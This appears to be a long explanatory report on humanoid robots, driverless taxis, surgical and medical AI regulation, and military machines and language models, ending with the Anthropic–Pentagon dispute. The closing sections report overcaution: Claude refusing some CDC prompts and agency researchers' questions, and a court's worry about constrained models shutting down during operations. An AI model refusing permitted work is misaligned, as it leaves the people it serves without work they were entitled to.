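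Robotera has put similar systems in 11 postal centres in Guangdong province, and in November it began working with DHL. If these projects succeed, they will mostly show that humanoids can work alongside specialised machines. They would be evidence of convergence in the market if humanoids took over most of the work, or if postal services stopped buying sorters.

### Trials in car factories

Carmakers were among the first companies to try humanoids in production. BMW tested Figure 02, made by the American company Figure, at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. After what Edwards's article describes as a successful pilot, BMW said it would deploy the newer Figure 03. This decision is better evidence than a demonstration, because BMW has seen how the robot performs on its own site. But Bieller told Reuters that carmakers' pilots involved single-digit, or sometimes double-digit, numbers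 of robots.

Other companies report a wider range of jobs. Teams of UBTECH's Walker S robots have moved, sorted, assembled and inspected parts on trial production lines. Groups of AgiBot's G2 robots work on lines that make consumer electronics and car components. Edwards, whose company sells a different kind of automation, accepts that Agility's humanoids have proved useful in warehouses.

The number of jobs each robot does matters more here than the number of robots. A humanoid that loads the same part for a thousand hours shows that it can last, but an arm bolted to the floor might have done the same work. If the humanoid also inspected welds and carried bins in the same day, that would be stronger evidence that it is general-purpose, especially if no engineer had to prepare it for each job. UBTECH's list covers four kinds of work, but each robot on the team may have done only one.

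### The case for the human shape

Stairs, door handles and trolleys fit human bodies, so a robot of the same size and reach could use them as they are. Robotera says that postal centres can install its robots without rebuilding their lines, whereas a company installing a specialised machine may have to stop work while it moves its conveyors. This is a good argument for arms at human height, but Robotera's robots fit these lines without legs. The argument is weaker for new warehouses, which a company can design around whichever machines are cheapest.

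Advocates also argue that one design for many jobs would sell in large numbers, which would lower its price. Edwards accepts the point about volume. He doubts that humanoids pay for themselves today, but he expects Tesla to reach viable prices years before its rivals because it knows how to manufacture complicated machines at scale.

Industrial arms currently benefit much more than humanoids from large production runs. Fortune reports that China had more than 330 humanoid models in 2025. Even if all 18,000 robots in IDC's worldwide total were Chinese, that would average only about 55 per model. AgiBot and Unitree made far more than the average, leaving very few for everyone else. Humanoids have also gained better motors and batteries from drones and electric cars, but makers of other robots can buy these parts too.

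The third argument is that recordings of people are a natural source of training data for a machine with human proportions, because its movements can follow a person's fairly closely. According to Hindustan Times, a San Francisco start-up called Asimov pays people to wear sensors while they work, and sometimes offers to pay a person's entire salary if the work is interesting enough.

Recordings of human movements mostly teach robots how to use their arms and hands, so they give little reason to build robots with legs. Robot hands also lack some of the sense of touch that these movements depend on. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, says that even very dexterous robot hands can't match the sensitivity of human ones. A person can find a single grain of sand by touch.

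Better models may weaken this argument further. Physical Intelligence has already transferred shirt folding to arms much heavier than the ones it used to collect the data. If models get better at adapting a skill to a new body, makers will have less reason to choose a body that resembles the source of the data. Robots that come to share the same kind of model could therefore be less likely to converge on the same kind of body.

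### The case against it

The parcel figures are a strong argument against using humanoids in a large sorting hall, where a robot would do one job all day, but a weak argument against using them in a workshop with many short jobs.

Durability is a more serious objection to humanoids. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* lists cycle times, energy use and maintenance costs among the measures on which humanoids must compete with existing automation. A human shape requires many moving parts, each of which can fail. Robotera's M7.1 has 42 degrees of freedom (independent ways it can move), while a typical industrial arm has six. If each degree of freedom needs one joint, and each joint fails on average once in ten years, the arm would break down about every 20 months and the M7.1 about every three months.

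Makers can respond by simplifying the robot or strengthening its parts. Robotera's M7.1 has 24 degrees of freedom in its hands, but the company also offers simpler grippers. Reflex, a company in Brooklyn, wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends. If a robot bent a wire once per pick and made 1,000 picks an hour for 20 hours a day, it would reach 20 million bends in 1,000 days. That would be respectable for a new machine, though a factory might expect its equipment to last much longer.

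Strength also conflicts with safety. A robot that can lift heavy parts can injure someone who gets in its way. Factories often keep strong robot arms behind fences, but fencing off a robot meant to work among people removes much of its advantage. Legs make the problem worse because a two-legged robot may fall over when someone cuts the power, whereas a bolted-down arm can usually stop safely. A maker can limit the robot's strength, which rules out some jobs, or give it a heavy base, which gives up part of the human shape.

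### Prices

The objection that humanoid robots cost too much has weakened fastest. Hindustan Times reports that the average price of Unitree's humanoids fell 72%, from 593,400 yuan (then about $82,600) in 2023 to 166,400 yuan in 2025.

The average price can fall without any robot becoming cheaper. If a company that sold only large robots at 600,000 yuan starts selling nine small ones at 100,000 yuan for every large one, its average price drops to 150,000 yuan. Counterpoint says that Unitree's small G1 accounted for most of its shipments in the first half of 2026, so some of the 72% drop probably comes from a shift toward smaller robots.

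Righetti's comparison is more useful because it compares similar machines. One of the first humanoids in his laboratory cost around $1 million in the mid-2000s, and he says an equivalent from a large Chinese maker now costs around $50,000. Large factory robots can still cost much more. In 2025, UBTECH earned about 820 million yuan from 1,079 full-size humanoids and related services, or about 760,000 yuan per robot. That average was more than four times Unitree's, partly because it includes services.

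Edwards cites a leading developer who put the cost of one humanoid at several hundred thousand dollars. At that price, he says, a robot has to work around the clock to make financial sense. A company with that much work could spend the same money on specialised machines and recover it sooner. In the cost model, the cheaper body lowers a general robot's hourly cost but not the cost of teaching it each new job. Not every buyer can get the low prices. Edwards notes that the US communications regulator has moved to ban imports of Chinese humanoids on national security grounds.

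### Wheels instead of legs

Many humanoids now aimed at commercial work have no legs. Galbot's S1, built to handle heavy loads in factories and warehouses, has two arms and a wheeled base. AgiBot's G series and Reflex's two-metre robot also move on wheels. Chip.pl questions the point of paying for a robot that can climb stairs and recover its balance if it spends its whole shift beside a conveyor. Legged robots still sell well for uses such as shows and research, where walking is part of the attraction, and companies such as Figure and Agility still offer them for industrial work.

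The IFR's definition of a humanoid does not require legs. The robot must look somewhat like a person and operate autonomously in surroundings designed for people. Unitree, whose humanoids have legs, objects to AgiBot counting wheeled robots as humanoids, according to Xataka. The dispute affects which company can claim to be the largest maker and what would count as convergence in body shape. A wheeled machine with two arms and a camera is not very different from two industrial arms on a mobile platform. If such machines count as humanoids, sales of humanoids could grow enormously without most machines becoming much more human in shape.

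The companies arguing about what shape robots should take have a commercial interest in the answer. Unitree profits if customers want legs, Robotera if they are content with an upper body, and Edwards's company if they keep buying dedicated parcel systems. But Edwards expects humanoids to compete once manufacturers lower their price, a prediction that goes partly against his interest. His objection is therefore to their current cost.

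### In the home

Specialised robots have an even larger lead in homes. For every humanoid in IDC's count for 2025, people bought about 1,900 consumer robots. Most consumer robots do simple household jobs, such as cleaning floors. Their sales rose by 37% in a year, so interest in humanoids has not yet reduced demand for consumer robots.

Homes could suit general machines better than factories do, because few households have room for a separate robot for every chore. Hindustan Times expects early general robots to do mostly low-value, low-intensity work, perhaps around the home. UBTECH has started a home brand called UWORLD, but it focuses on companionship, education and entertainment, which require much less dexterity than washing dishes.

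A few customers can already hire a humanoid to clean. Tau Robotics charges $60 an hour to bring one to a home in San Francisco. Asimov instead sends a human cleaner covered in sensors, free for the first three hours and from $10 an hour for later visits. Both companies also want the data, so their prices are not a reliable guide to what cleaning costs. Asimov makes only the first visit free because recordings of a new home are worth more to it than further recordings of the same one.

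A family might accept a robot that took all afternoon to do the laundry, but a factory would not accept such slow work. The robot would still have to finish the job, which no model did in Artificial Analysis's simulated test.

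## Self-driving cars and medical machines in service

Driverless taxis complete hundreds of thousands of paid trips a week in American cities, in vehicles built only for transport. Surgical robots are equally specialized machines, but surgeons still do nearly all the work. In both fields, the software may be becoming more general, while regulators still approve each machine for stated uses.

### Where a driverless car may drive

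Each driverless taxi company limits its cars to a specified operational design domain, which BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) defines as the conditions in which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". These can include places, times of day, weather and kinds of road. Under guidance from the University of York, a developer has to demonstrate that the car can drive safely inside the domain, detect when the conditions no longer hold, and then reach a safe state, for instance by stopping or handing control to a person. A developer who can't demonstrate this may have to narrow the domain.

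De Goes measured generality by how much conditions can vary before a system fails. The domain applies roughly that idea by setting the conditions in which a car is allowed to drive itself. Level 5 is the top of the industry's scale, and its domain is unlimited, according to iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*, a summary of an international standard. Today's driverless taxis are at level 4, which means they can drive without a human only inside their domain.

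Alphabet's Waymo has expanded in stages where and under what conditions its cars can drive. An early permit from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) covered parts of two counties and roads with limits up to 65 mph, in rain and light fog. In an August 2026 filing, Waymo (2026) listed freeways, city streets, rural roads, car parks and driveways, at all speed limits. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* concerned adding San Diego, Sacramento and a new van, the Ojai. Other companies had much narrower limits. In an older list of permits, the DMV restricted WeRide to daytime driving in San Jose and Santa Clara, at up to 50 mph.

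A domain can also shrink. On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred driverless Waymos from every freeway in California, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Three of the cars had driven into a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all five areas that had them, according to Potter (2026) in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It had already paused them in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June over similar mistakes.

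The cars could stay in lane at 65 mph but failed to recognize what workers and police officers were doing, which takes some knowledge of people as well as of roads.

### Fleets and crashes

Waymo provided more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 2026, up from about 50,000 in May 2024, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Tesla is much smaller but growing fast. It had 42 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas in May and more than 1,500 in November, according to KEDT's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). Amazon's Zoox also runs driverless taxis. The other figures below come from Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026), Waymo's safety data and AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026).

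| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | about 4,000 in October 2026 | over 1,500 registered in Texas |
| Where it takes passengers | 15 US metropolitan areas | parts of Texas and Florida |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | 3.11 million, January to mid-October 2026 |
| Freeway rides | suspended | none |

A taxi also has to get to where its passengers are, which costs money. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. If exactly half are empty, each paid mile has to cover the cost of two. Waymo's August filing also covers goods delivery, so the same car might earn money by carrying parcels when it has no passengers.

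Waymo calculates that its cars have had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas (about 3 instead of 58), and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. These are the company's own calculations, though it uses crash reports that federal rules require. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million miles up to 2024. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers overall but a higher rate in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's newer figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes. The difference may come from the later period or from counting different kinds of crash.

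Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, so the safety record is little help in judging whether the DMV was right to ban them.

Tesla has too few miles for a comparison with Waymo. Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, reported the company's claim from July. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about 1.4 over that distance. If crashes occur independently, the chance that average human drivers would have had none is

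e^(−1.43) ≈ 0.24

so a quarter of such groups of drivers could have made the same boast. By October Tesla was reporting no injuries in 3.11 million miles, which is much harder to do by luck at the human rate. But a fleet as safe as Waymo, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, would still have about a 12% chance of reporting none, so Tesla's record could be as good as Waymo's or somewhat worse.

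Tesla's count also excludes miles driven with safety monitors on board, and its taxis drive in easier conditions. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026) says they operate mainly in limited areas and at low speeds. In the 43 crash reports available for the taxis, the median speed before impact was 1 mph and the highest was 29 mph.

### How much of a driving model comes from a general one

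Waymo once used a separate model for each part of driving, such as one for spotting pedestrians and another for traffic lights. In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company says this became impossible to maintain and that it now uses fewer, larger "specialized foundation models". Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the parts work together:

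1. A fast network combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a description of the scene.
2. A slower vision-language model studies the camera images for meaning. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general model, and fine-tuned it on driving. If a vehicle is burning ahead and the lane beside it is clear, this model can suggest another route.
3. A third network takes both results, predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path for the car.
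4. A separate system checks the path against physical limits and traffic law, and can reject it.

The full model is too large for a car, so Waymo distils it into a smaller one. It also adapts the large model into a simulator and a critic that looks for bad driving in the records. The 2023 post about Drexler's theory predicted much the same sequence, with companies training a broad model and then shrinking it for one job.

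Only the second step clearly comes from a general model of images and text. Waymo says such models are too slow to control the car and too poor at judging space. Its researchers went further with an experimental model called EMMA. Vanhoucke's slides in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* show that EMMA is based on Gemini, takes in images and text, and outputs the points the car should pass through next. According to *WOD-E2E* (2025), it also detects objects in three dimensions and interprets the road within the same language-based system.

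Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, which controls arms and a humanoid, is also built on Gemini. A driverless taxi and a laboratory humanoid therefore already use models derived from Gemini, which is among the best evidence that very different machines are converging on the same model. The overlap is partial, because the taxi also depends on a fast network that Waymo designed for driving. Waymo could find out how much Gemini contributes by replacing step 2 with a model trained only on road data and testing both versions on burning cars and police hand signals.

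The British company Wayve combined language and steering more directly in LINGO-2, a 2024 system that joined a vision model to a language model. It drove on public roads while explaining its actions. Because LINGO-2 was a research system, it doesn't show how much of Wayve's commercial software comes from language models.

Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) groups Wayve with Tesla and Waabi as companies that favour "end-to-end" systems, in which one neural network turns sensor data directly into steering commands. Srikanth Thirumalai of Waymo told Axios that purely end-to-end systems do not meet his company's safety standard. Waymo has an interest in saying so, since a standard that requires years of testing would protect its lead. The dispute also has less to do with generality than it may seem, because an end-to-end network may be able to do nothing but drive,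 while a car with several networks may use one derived from a very general model.

### From cars to humanoids

Tesla plans to run its cars and its humanoid robot, Optimus, on one model, which is more ambitious than either approach. So far, passengers can see software being shared only between cars. The Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, runs the same software as Tesla's Model Y taxis, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026).

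XPeng, a Chinese carmaker, announced in November 2025 that a new generation of its vision-language-action model would be used in its cars, driverless taxis and humanoid robot, IRON. It showed IRON walking very much like a person, but this is weak evidence for a shared model because robots can learn to walk in simulation without any data from cars. A comparison between a humanoid trained on XPeng's driving data and one trained without it would have been stronger evidence.

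Tesla's vehicle designs are becoming more specialised. A person can drive a Model Y to places the software can't handle and load it with luggage for five, whereas the Cybercab has room for two people and can't drive without its software. According to Teslarati, Elon Musk argues that cars carry about 1.2 people on average, so a two-seater could cover roughly 90% of passenger miles. He plans a larger driverless Model Y for families and groups.

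If the driving software already exists, designing another body for it costs much less than developing a complete new system. A company can then afford to design one car for commuters and another for families. If machines converge on the same model, they may therefore come in more kinds of body.

### Who operates when a robot operates

With the best-known surgical robot, Intuitive's da Vinci, the surgeon decides where to cut, and the robot repeats the surgeon's hand movements on a smaller scale and filters out tremor. Surgeons used da Vinci robots in about 2.7 million operations in 2024, by the company's count. Some other robots perform one step on their own. With AquaBeam, for example, the surgeon marks prostate tissue on an ultrasound image, and the robot removes it with a jet of water while the surgeon watches.

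Surgical robots are specialised machines that still rely mostly on the surgeon's intelligence. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, classified 49 robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023. On a scale from 1 to 5, 86% were at level 1, where the robot only assists. Another 6% were at level 3, where the robot can plan part of a procedure and carry it out under supervision, and none were higher. The FDA recognised only two of the 49 as using machine learning.

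Laboratories have gone much further. In *SRT-H* (2025), Kim and colleagues used human demonstrations to train a robot to do one phase of a gallbladder removal, clipping and then cutting a duct and an artery. One model processes camera images and writes the next instruction in words, including corrections when a movement has gone wrong. Another turns the instruction into movements. The robot completed all 17 tasks on each of eight pig gallbladders without human help.

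The anatomy differed from one gallbladder to the next, so the robot couldn't replay a recording. This makes it one of the strongest demonstrations of autonomous surgery so far, but the organs came from dead animals, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing. Eight successes in eight attempts are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%, by the same calculation as for household robots. In 2022 another robot, STAR, did a narrower job in the harder setting of living pigs, sewing pieces of intestine together.

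Much like Waymo's car, the gallbladder system has a slower part that uses language and a faster part that controls movement. Engineers can copy that design without sharing a trained model. A hospital could buy a taxi company's language model for the slower part and still need surgical recordings for the faster one.

### The devices that hospitals can buy

Most medical AI in use has no moving parts. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,247 entries in July 2025, and the agency has added more since. About three-quarters were for radiology. Many do a single job, such as measuring a heart chamber or moving a suspicious scan to the top of a radiologist's queue.

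The list counts products, so it can't show how many of them share a model. In early 2025 Aidoc received clearance for software that flags scans with possible rib fractures. The software is built on the company's own foundation model, CARE1. Aidoc intends to use CARE1 for many other conditions, but that clearance covered only rib fractures. If Aidoc sells 20 products built on CARE1, the list will have 20 more entries for specialised devices even though the underlying models have converged.

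### Intended use and intended purpose

The one-condition clearance follows from US law, which defines a medical device partly by its intended use. A camping torch becomes a medical device when somebody sells it for examining patients' pupils. The FDA infers the intended use from the seller's claims, the product's design and the circumstances of the sale. A disclaimer helps less if the advertisements show doctors using the product to diagnose patients.

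Most devices reach the US market after their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which requires the same intended use. If Aidoc's rib-fracture product could also find tumours, Aidoc would need separate authorisation to sell it for that purpose. Doctors, however, may use a cleared device for another purpose if they judge it right for a patient, although the maker may not advertise that use.

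The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, similarly relies on an AI system's intended purpose, which it defines as the use the provider specifies in the instructions, advertisements and technical documents. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. Most software that helps diagnose disease falls into this group.

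A model that can do hundreds of things fits this scheme badly, so the Act has a separate category for general-purpose AI models, defined by "significant generality" and the ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Their makers must document training and testing, tell the companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training a model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model could cause harm on a very large scale. Its maker must also test for such risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

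### A chatbot becomes a diagnostic tool

Suppose a company sells a general chatbot in Europe and states in its terms that the product is not for diagnosis. A hospital fine-tunes the underlying model on its own records. It then gives its doctors a tool that reads a patient's notes and suggests what is wrong. Under the Act as adopted, the duties divide roughly as follows:

- The company keeps its duties as the maker of a general-purpose model. It doesn't become responsible for the diagnostic tool just because the tool contains its model.
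- The hospital has changed the purpose. If the new tool is high-risk, the Act treats the hospital as its provider. Once the high-risk rules apply, the hospital has to manage risks, check the quality of its data, test accuracy, keep technical records, design the tool so that people can oversee it and have it assessed before use. It is also the manufacturer of a medical device, with the separate duties that device law imposes.
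- The company must give the hospital the information and technical access it reasonably needs to do this. But the company escapes this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Whether "not for diagnosis" is clear enough could become an expensive question.
- The hospital also has duties as the user of a high-risk system. It must assign trained staff to oversee the tool, monitor how it performs and keep its logs.

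Fine-tuning will rarely make the hospital responsible for the general model as well. The European Commission suggested in 2025 guidance that whoever modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If training took 10^25 operations, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10^24. A hospital that fine-tuned the model with 10^20 operations would use less than 1/30,000 of that.

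The outcome also depends on whether the tool leaves the hospital. European device law lets hospitals make devices for their own patients without the usual outside assessment if no equivalent product on the market meets the patients' needs and the hospital meets conditions on quality and documentation. Because the requirement for outside assessment makes a medical AI system high-risk under the Act, an exempt tool may avoid the Act's heaviest duties. The hospital would lose the exemption if it sold the tool to another clinic.

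A doctor who types symptoms into the unmodified chatbot is a harder case. Product law mostly doesn't apply, because nobody has built or sold a new product. If the answer harms the patient, the doctor's ordinary professional responsibility matters more, and the hospital's may too if it encouraged the practice.

### Separate machines or separate labels

These rules mostly distinguish between uses. California's freeway ban stopped Waymo's cars from carrying passengers on some roads, but the same software can still drive on those roads with a specialist behind the wheel. Aidoc can likewise use one model for many products if it gathers evidence for each use. The law therefore leaves plenty of room for models to converge, though it makes a single machine hard to sell for every medical purpose at once.

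Approval costs affect this choice less than people might expect. Suppose a general medical model costs $40 million to build and $1 million to adapt to each use, while a specialised one costs $5 million per use. The general model breaks even at 40/(5 − 1) = 10 uses. If approval adds $2 million per use to both, the break-even point is still 40/(7 − 3) = 10 uses. However, once the general model exists, approval raises the minimum value a use must have to be worth serving from $1 million to $3 million. This would hurt people with rare diseases even if every company used the same model.

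The rules do favour specialised systems if evidence for a general one costs more. If approval costs $4 million per use for the general model and $2 million for the specialised one, the general model needs 40/(7 − 5) = 20 uses to match the cost of specialised ones. It is plausible that evidence for a chatbot would cost more, because a tester has to consider everything a doctor might type, whereas a rib-fracture detector takes in one kind of scan and gives one kind of answer.

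Updates add to the cost. Makers of general models release improved versions, sometimes every few months, but a hospital has tested only one version. It can keep that version and fall behind, or adopt the new one and repeat much of the testing. The FDA now lets makers get some future changes approved in advance if they specify what they will change and how they will check the result. This works best for a company that controls its own model. A hospital that rents a model can't easily specify changes that somebody else will make, so it might choose a smaller one that it can freeze and run on its own computers.

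## Military machines in service

Armies buy many machines that they expect to lose, so their bodies tend to be cheap and built for a single purpose. The software that steers these machines is becoming easier to move between vehicles, and staff officers use the same general-purpose language models as civilians.

### Why expendable machines stay narrow

Ukraine's defence ministry bought more than 1.5 million drones in 2024. For 2025 it planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones for roughly $2.6 billion, or a little under $600 each. Early that year the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70% of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed, and that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach a target. These wartime estimates are rough, but they show why buyers care so much about price.

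A general-purpose machine earns back its extra cost by doing many jobs, but an attack drone that flies only once does just one. Suppose a part that lets a machine do a second job costs $1,000. On a ground vehicle that makes 200 trips, the part adds $5 to the cost of each trip. On the drone, it adds the full $1,000 to a single flight, more than doubling the drone's cost for a second job it will never do.

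New threats have also led to new purpose-built machines. Russia's long-range attack drones cost tens of thousands of dollars each, while the best air-defence missiles cost millions. Ukrainian companies responded with small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars and whose only purpose is to bring down other drones.

Reusable military machines are more versatile than single-use ones. Ukraine planned to field about 15,000 ground robots in 2025, and some can carry ammunition one day and a stretcher the next. Such a vehicle has a fairly general body, like an industrial arm with interchangeable hands. It can carry wounded soldiers to a medic but cannot treat them.

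Both armies also fly camera drones that the Chinese company DJI designed for photographers. DJI suspended sales to both countries in April 2022, but its drones kept reaching the front through other sellers.

Companies have begun to offer humanoids to armies too. The best-known is Phantom, which the San Francisco start-up Foundation markets for both factory work and soldiers' work. The company has said that it sent two to Ukraine early in 2026. Two robots are enough for a trial, but not to show whether an army would buy thousands. A humanoid could use vehicles built for soldiers, but it would be expensive to lose, and in most military jobs it would compete with a simpler drone or tracked vehicle.

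### One program in many vehicles

Software doesn't have the drone's cost problem, because a company can copy it for almost nothing. Several companies now sell autonomy software for vehicles that they may not have built themselves:

- Shield AI's Hivemind is a set of programs and development tools for planning routes, avoiding obstacles and coordinating vehicles. The company says it has flown on small helicopters, jets and other aircraft.
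- Auterion sells an operating system and a small computer that fit drones from different makers. In 2025 it announced a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million to supply 33,000 kits for Ukraine, or about $1,500 per kit.
- Anduril's Lattice connects sensors and vehicles, including other companies' products, so that one operator can supervise many of them.

Sharing is possible because the work divides fairly well between a mission program, which decides where a vehicle should go, and the vehicle's own autopilot, which calculates how to move the rudder, wheels or rotors. Robot makers divide the work in a similar way when they have a model output the position of a hand and leave the joint angles to ordinary software.

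The best public evidence comes from a US programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the Air Force. Between December 2022 and September 2023, they tested AI programs from several teams, including Shield AI, on a modified F-16 fighter. Across 21 flights, the tests progressed to mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot, though DARPA didn't publish who won. Safety pilots were on board the AI-controlled aircraft, and DARPA says they never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights.

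DARPA also reported that engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of a single aircraft's flight software over those 21 flights, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight. This suggests that adapting autonomy software to a new body can take a lot of work, even if the program keeps the same name. This work is *a* in the cost formula, and its size can't be estimated from the companies' lists of compatible vehicles.

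The Air Force has since tried to lower that cost for the uncrewed jets it wants to fly alongside its fighters. It set a common interface between software and aircraft, then paired Shield AI's software with Anduril's prototype and Collins Aerospace's with General Atomics's. Anduril's aircraft can therefore fly with a competitor's software even though Anduril sells its own, Lattice. This is close to the test suggested earlier for Drexler's services, which was to swap in a rival's part.

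Independent accounts are less favorable than the makers' own. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's Lattice software stopped during a US Navy exercise. Anduril replied that failures are a normal part of testing. That may be true, but a fault in shared software can stop a whole fleet at once.

None of this shows that a jet and a boat run on the same trained model. Two vehicles can share route-planning code and a control screen while using separately trained systems to recognise objects. To show that its vehicles are converging on one model, a company would have to publish which weights they share and how much retraining each vehicle needed.

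### General models in armed forces

Language models have spread much faster than any of these machines. In December 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, opened a platform called GenAI.mil with a version of Google's Gemini. The platform reached 1.5 million users in six months (Constantin 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). At the end of August 2026 the department added versions of ChatGPT and Grok (The Ritz Herald, *War Department Adds ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil Platform*). More than 2 million people used the platform in one week in September (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*), or roughly two-thirds of the department's about 3 million military and civilian staff.

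These numbers are a better measure of how much people use the tools than of how useful the tools are. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told everyone in the department to log in and use them daily. Much of the use is also for ordinary office work. According to the department's release, quoted by The Ritz Herald, its version of ChatGPT supports unclassified documents for planning, policy, logistics and administration.

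Other uses are closer to combat, and Anthropic's Claude is the best documented because of a lawsuit. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Claude as a "general-purpose" language model and Anthropic's main commercial product. US defence and intelligence agencies have used it since 2024. By January 2026, the terms for military users allowed them to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, uses that the ordinary terms restricted more heavily.

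An appeals court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) says the US Department of War used Claude "in connection with various military operations". Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* relays an Al Jazeera report that these included the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. It is unclear what Claude did in that raid, and summarising documents would be very different from choosing targets. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military also used AI in its war with Iran and said humans made the final decisions.

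Other countries are doing the same. France's armed forces ministry has signed an agreement to use models from the French company Mistral. In 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted Llama, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download, into a tool for military intelligence. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company said the researchers had no permission. A few days later, Meta began allowing US defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama.

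These cases are hard to fit into the argument from purpose. Meta didn't train Llama for Chinese intelligence analysts, and Anthropic trained Claude largely for commercial customers. The models were useful to armies anyway, because soldiers and civilians both need to read reports, write code and compare plans.

The buyer's purpose still affects the final product. Anthropic made separate models, called Claude Gov, for national security users. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a US health agency, found that the commercial Claude refused some of its prompts, which shows why a new customer may need a modified model. Such changes cost far less than building a military language model from nothing. Military and civilian products are converging on the same underlying models, with a specialised version for each kind of buyer.

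### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over who decides what a general-purpose model may do. In autumn 2025 they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the consequences of a mistake. It also said that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

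The department argued that a supplier must not have a veto over lawful operations. According to Fox News, its spokesman Sean Parnell said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". The disagreement was therefore partly about control, not only about what the department planned to do. Thayer (2026) defends the department's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for a think tank aligned with Trump. He says a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses leaves commanders uncertain about a tool they depend on.

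On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. In early March, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged both designations, and the courts reached different results:

| | California district court | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
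| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish criticism | Because contract talks failed |
| Result | Struck down the designation | Upheld the designation, 2–1 |

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains how the wording of the two laws differs, which is why both rulings can stand. The California order still blocks the wider ban, while the department can exclude Anthropic from its own contracts. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the dissenting judge thought the second law required malicious intent too.

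The two courts also differed on how much influence a maker keeps over a model it has delivered. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's military usage limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, alter a deployed model, or shut it down. The department and its cloud suppliers tested each new model before using it.

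The appeals court's majority thought training could create the risk, even if Anthropic never changed the model again. Steptoe reports that the court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. The majority raised the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, in an opinion quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

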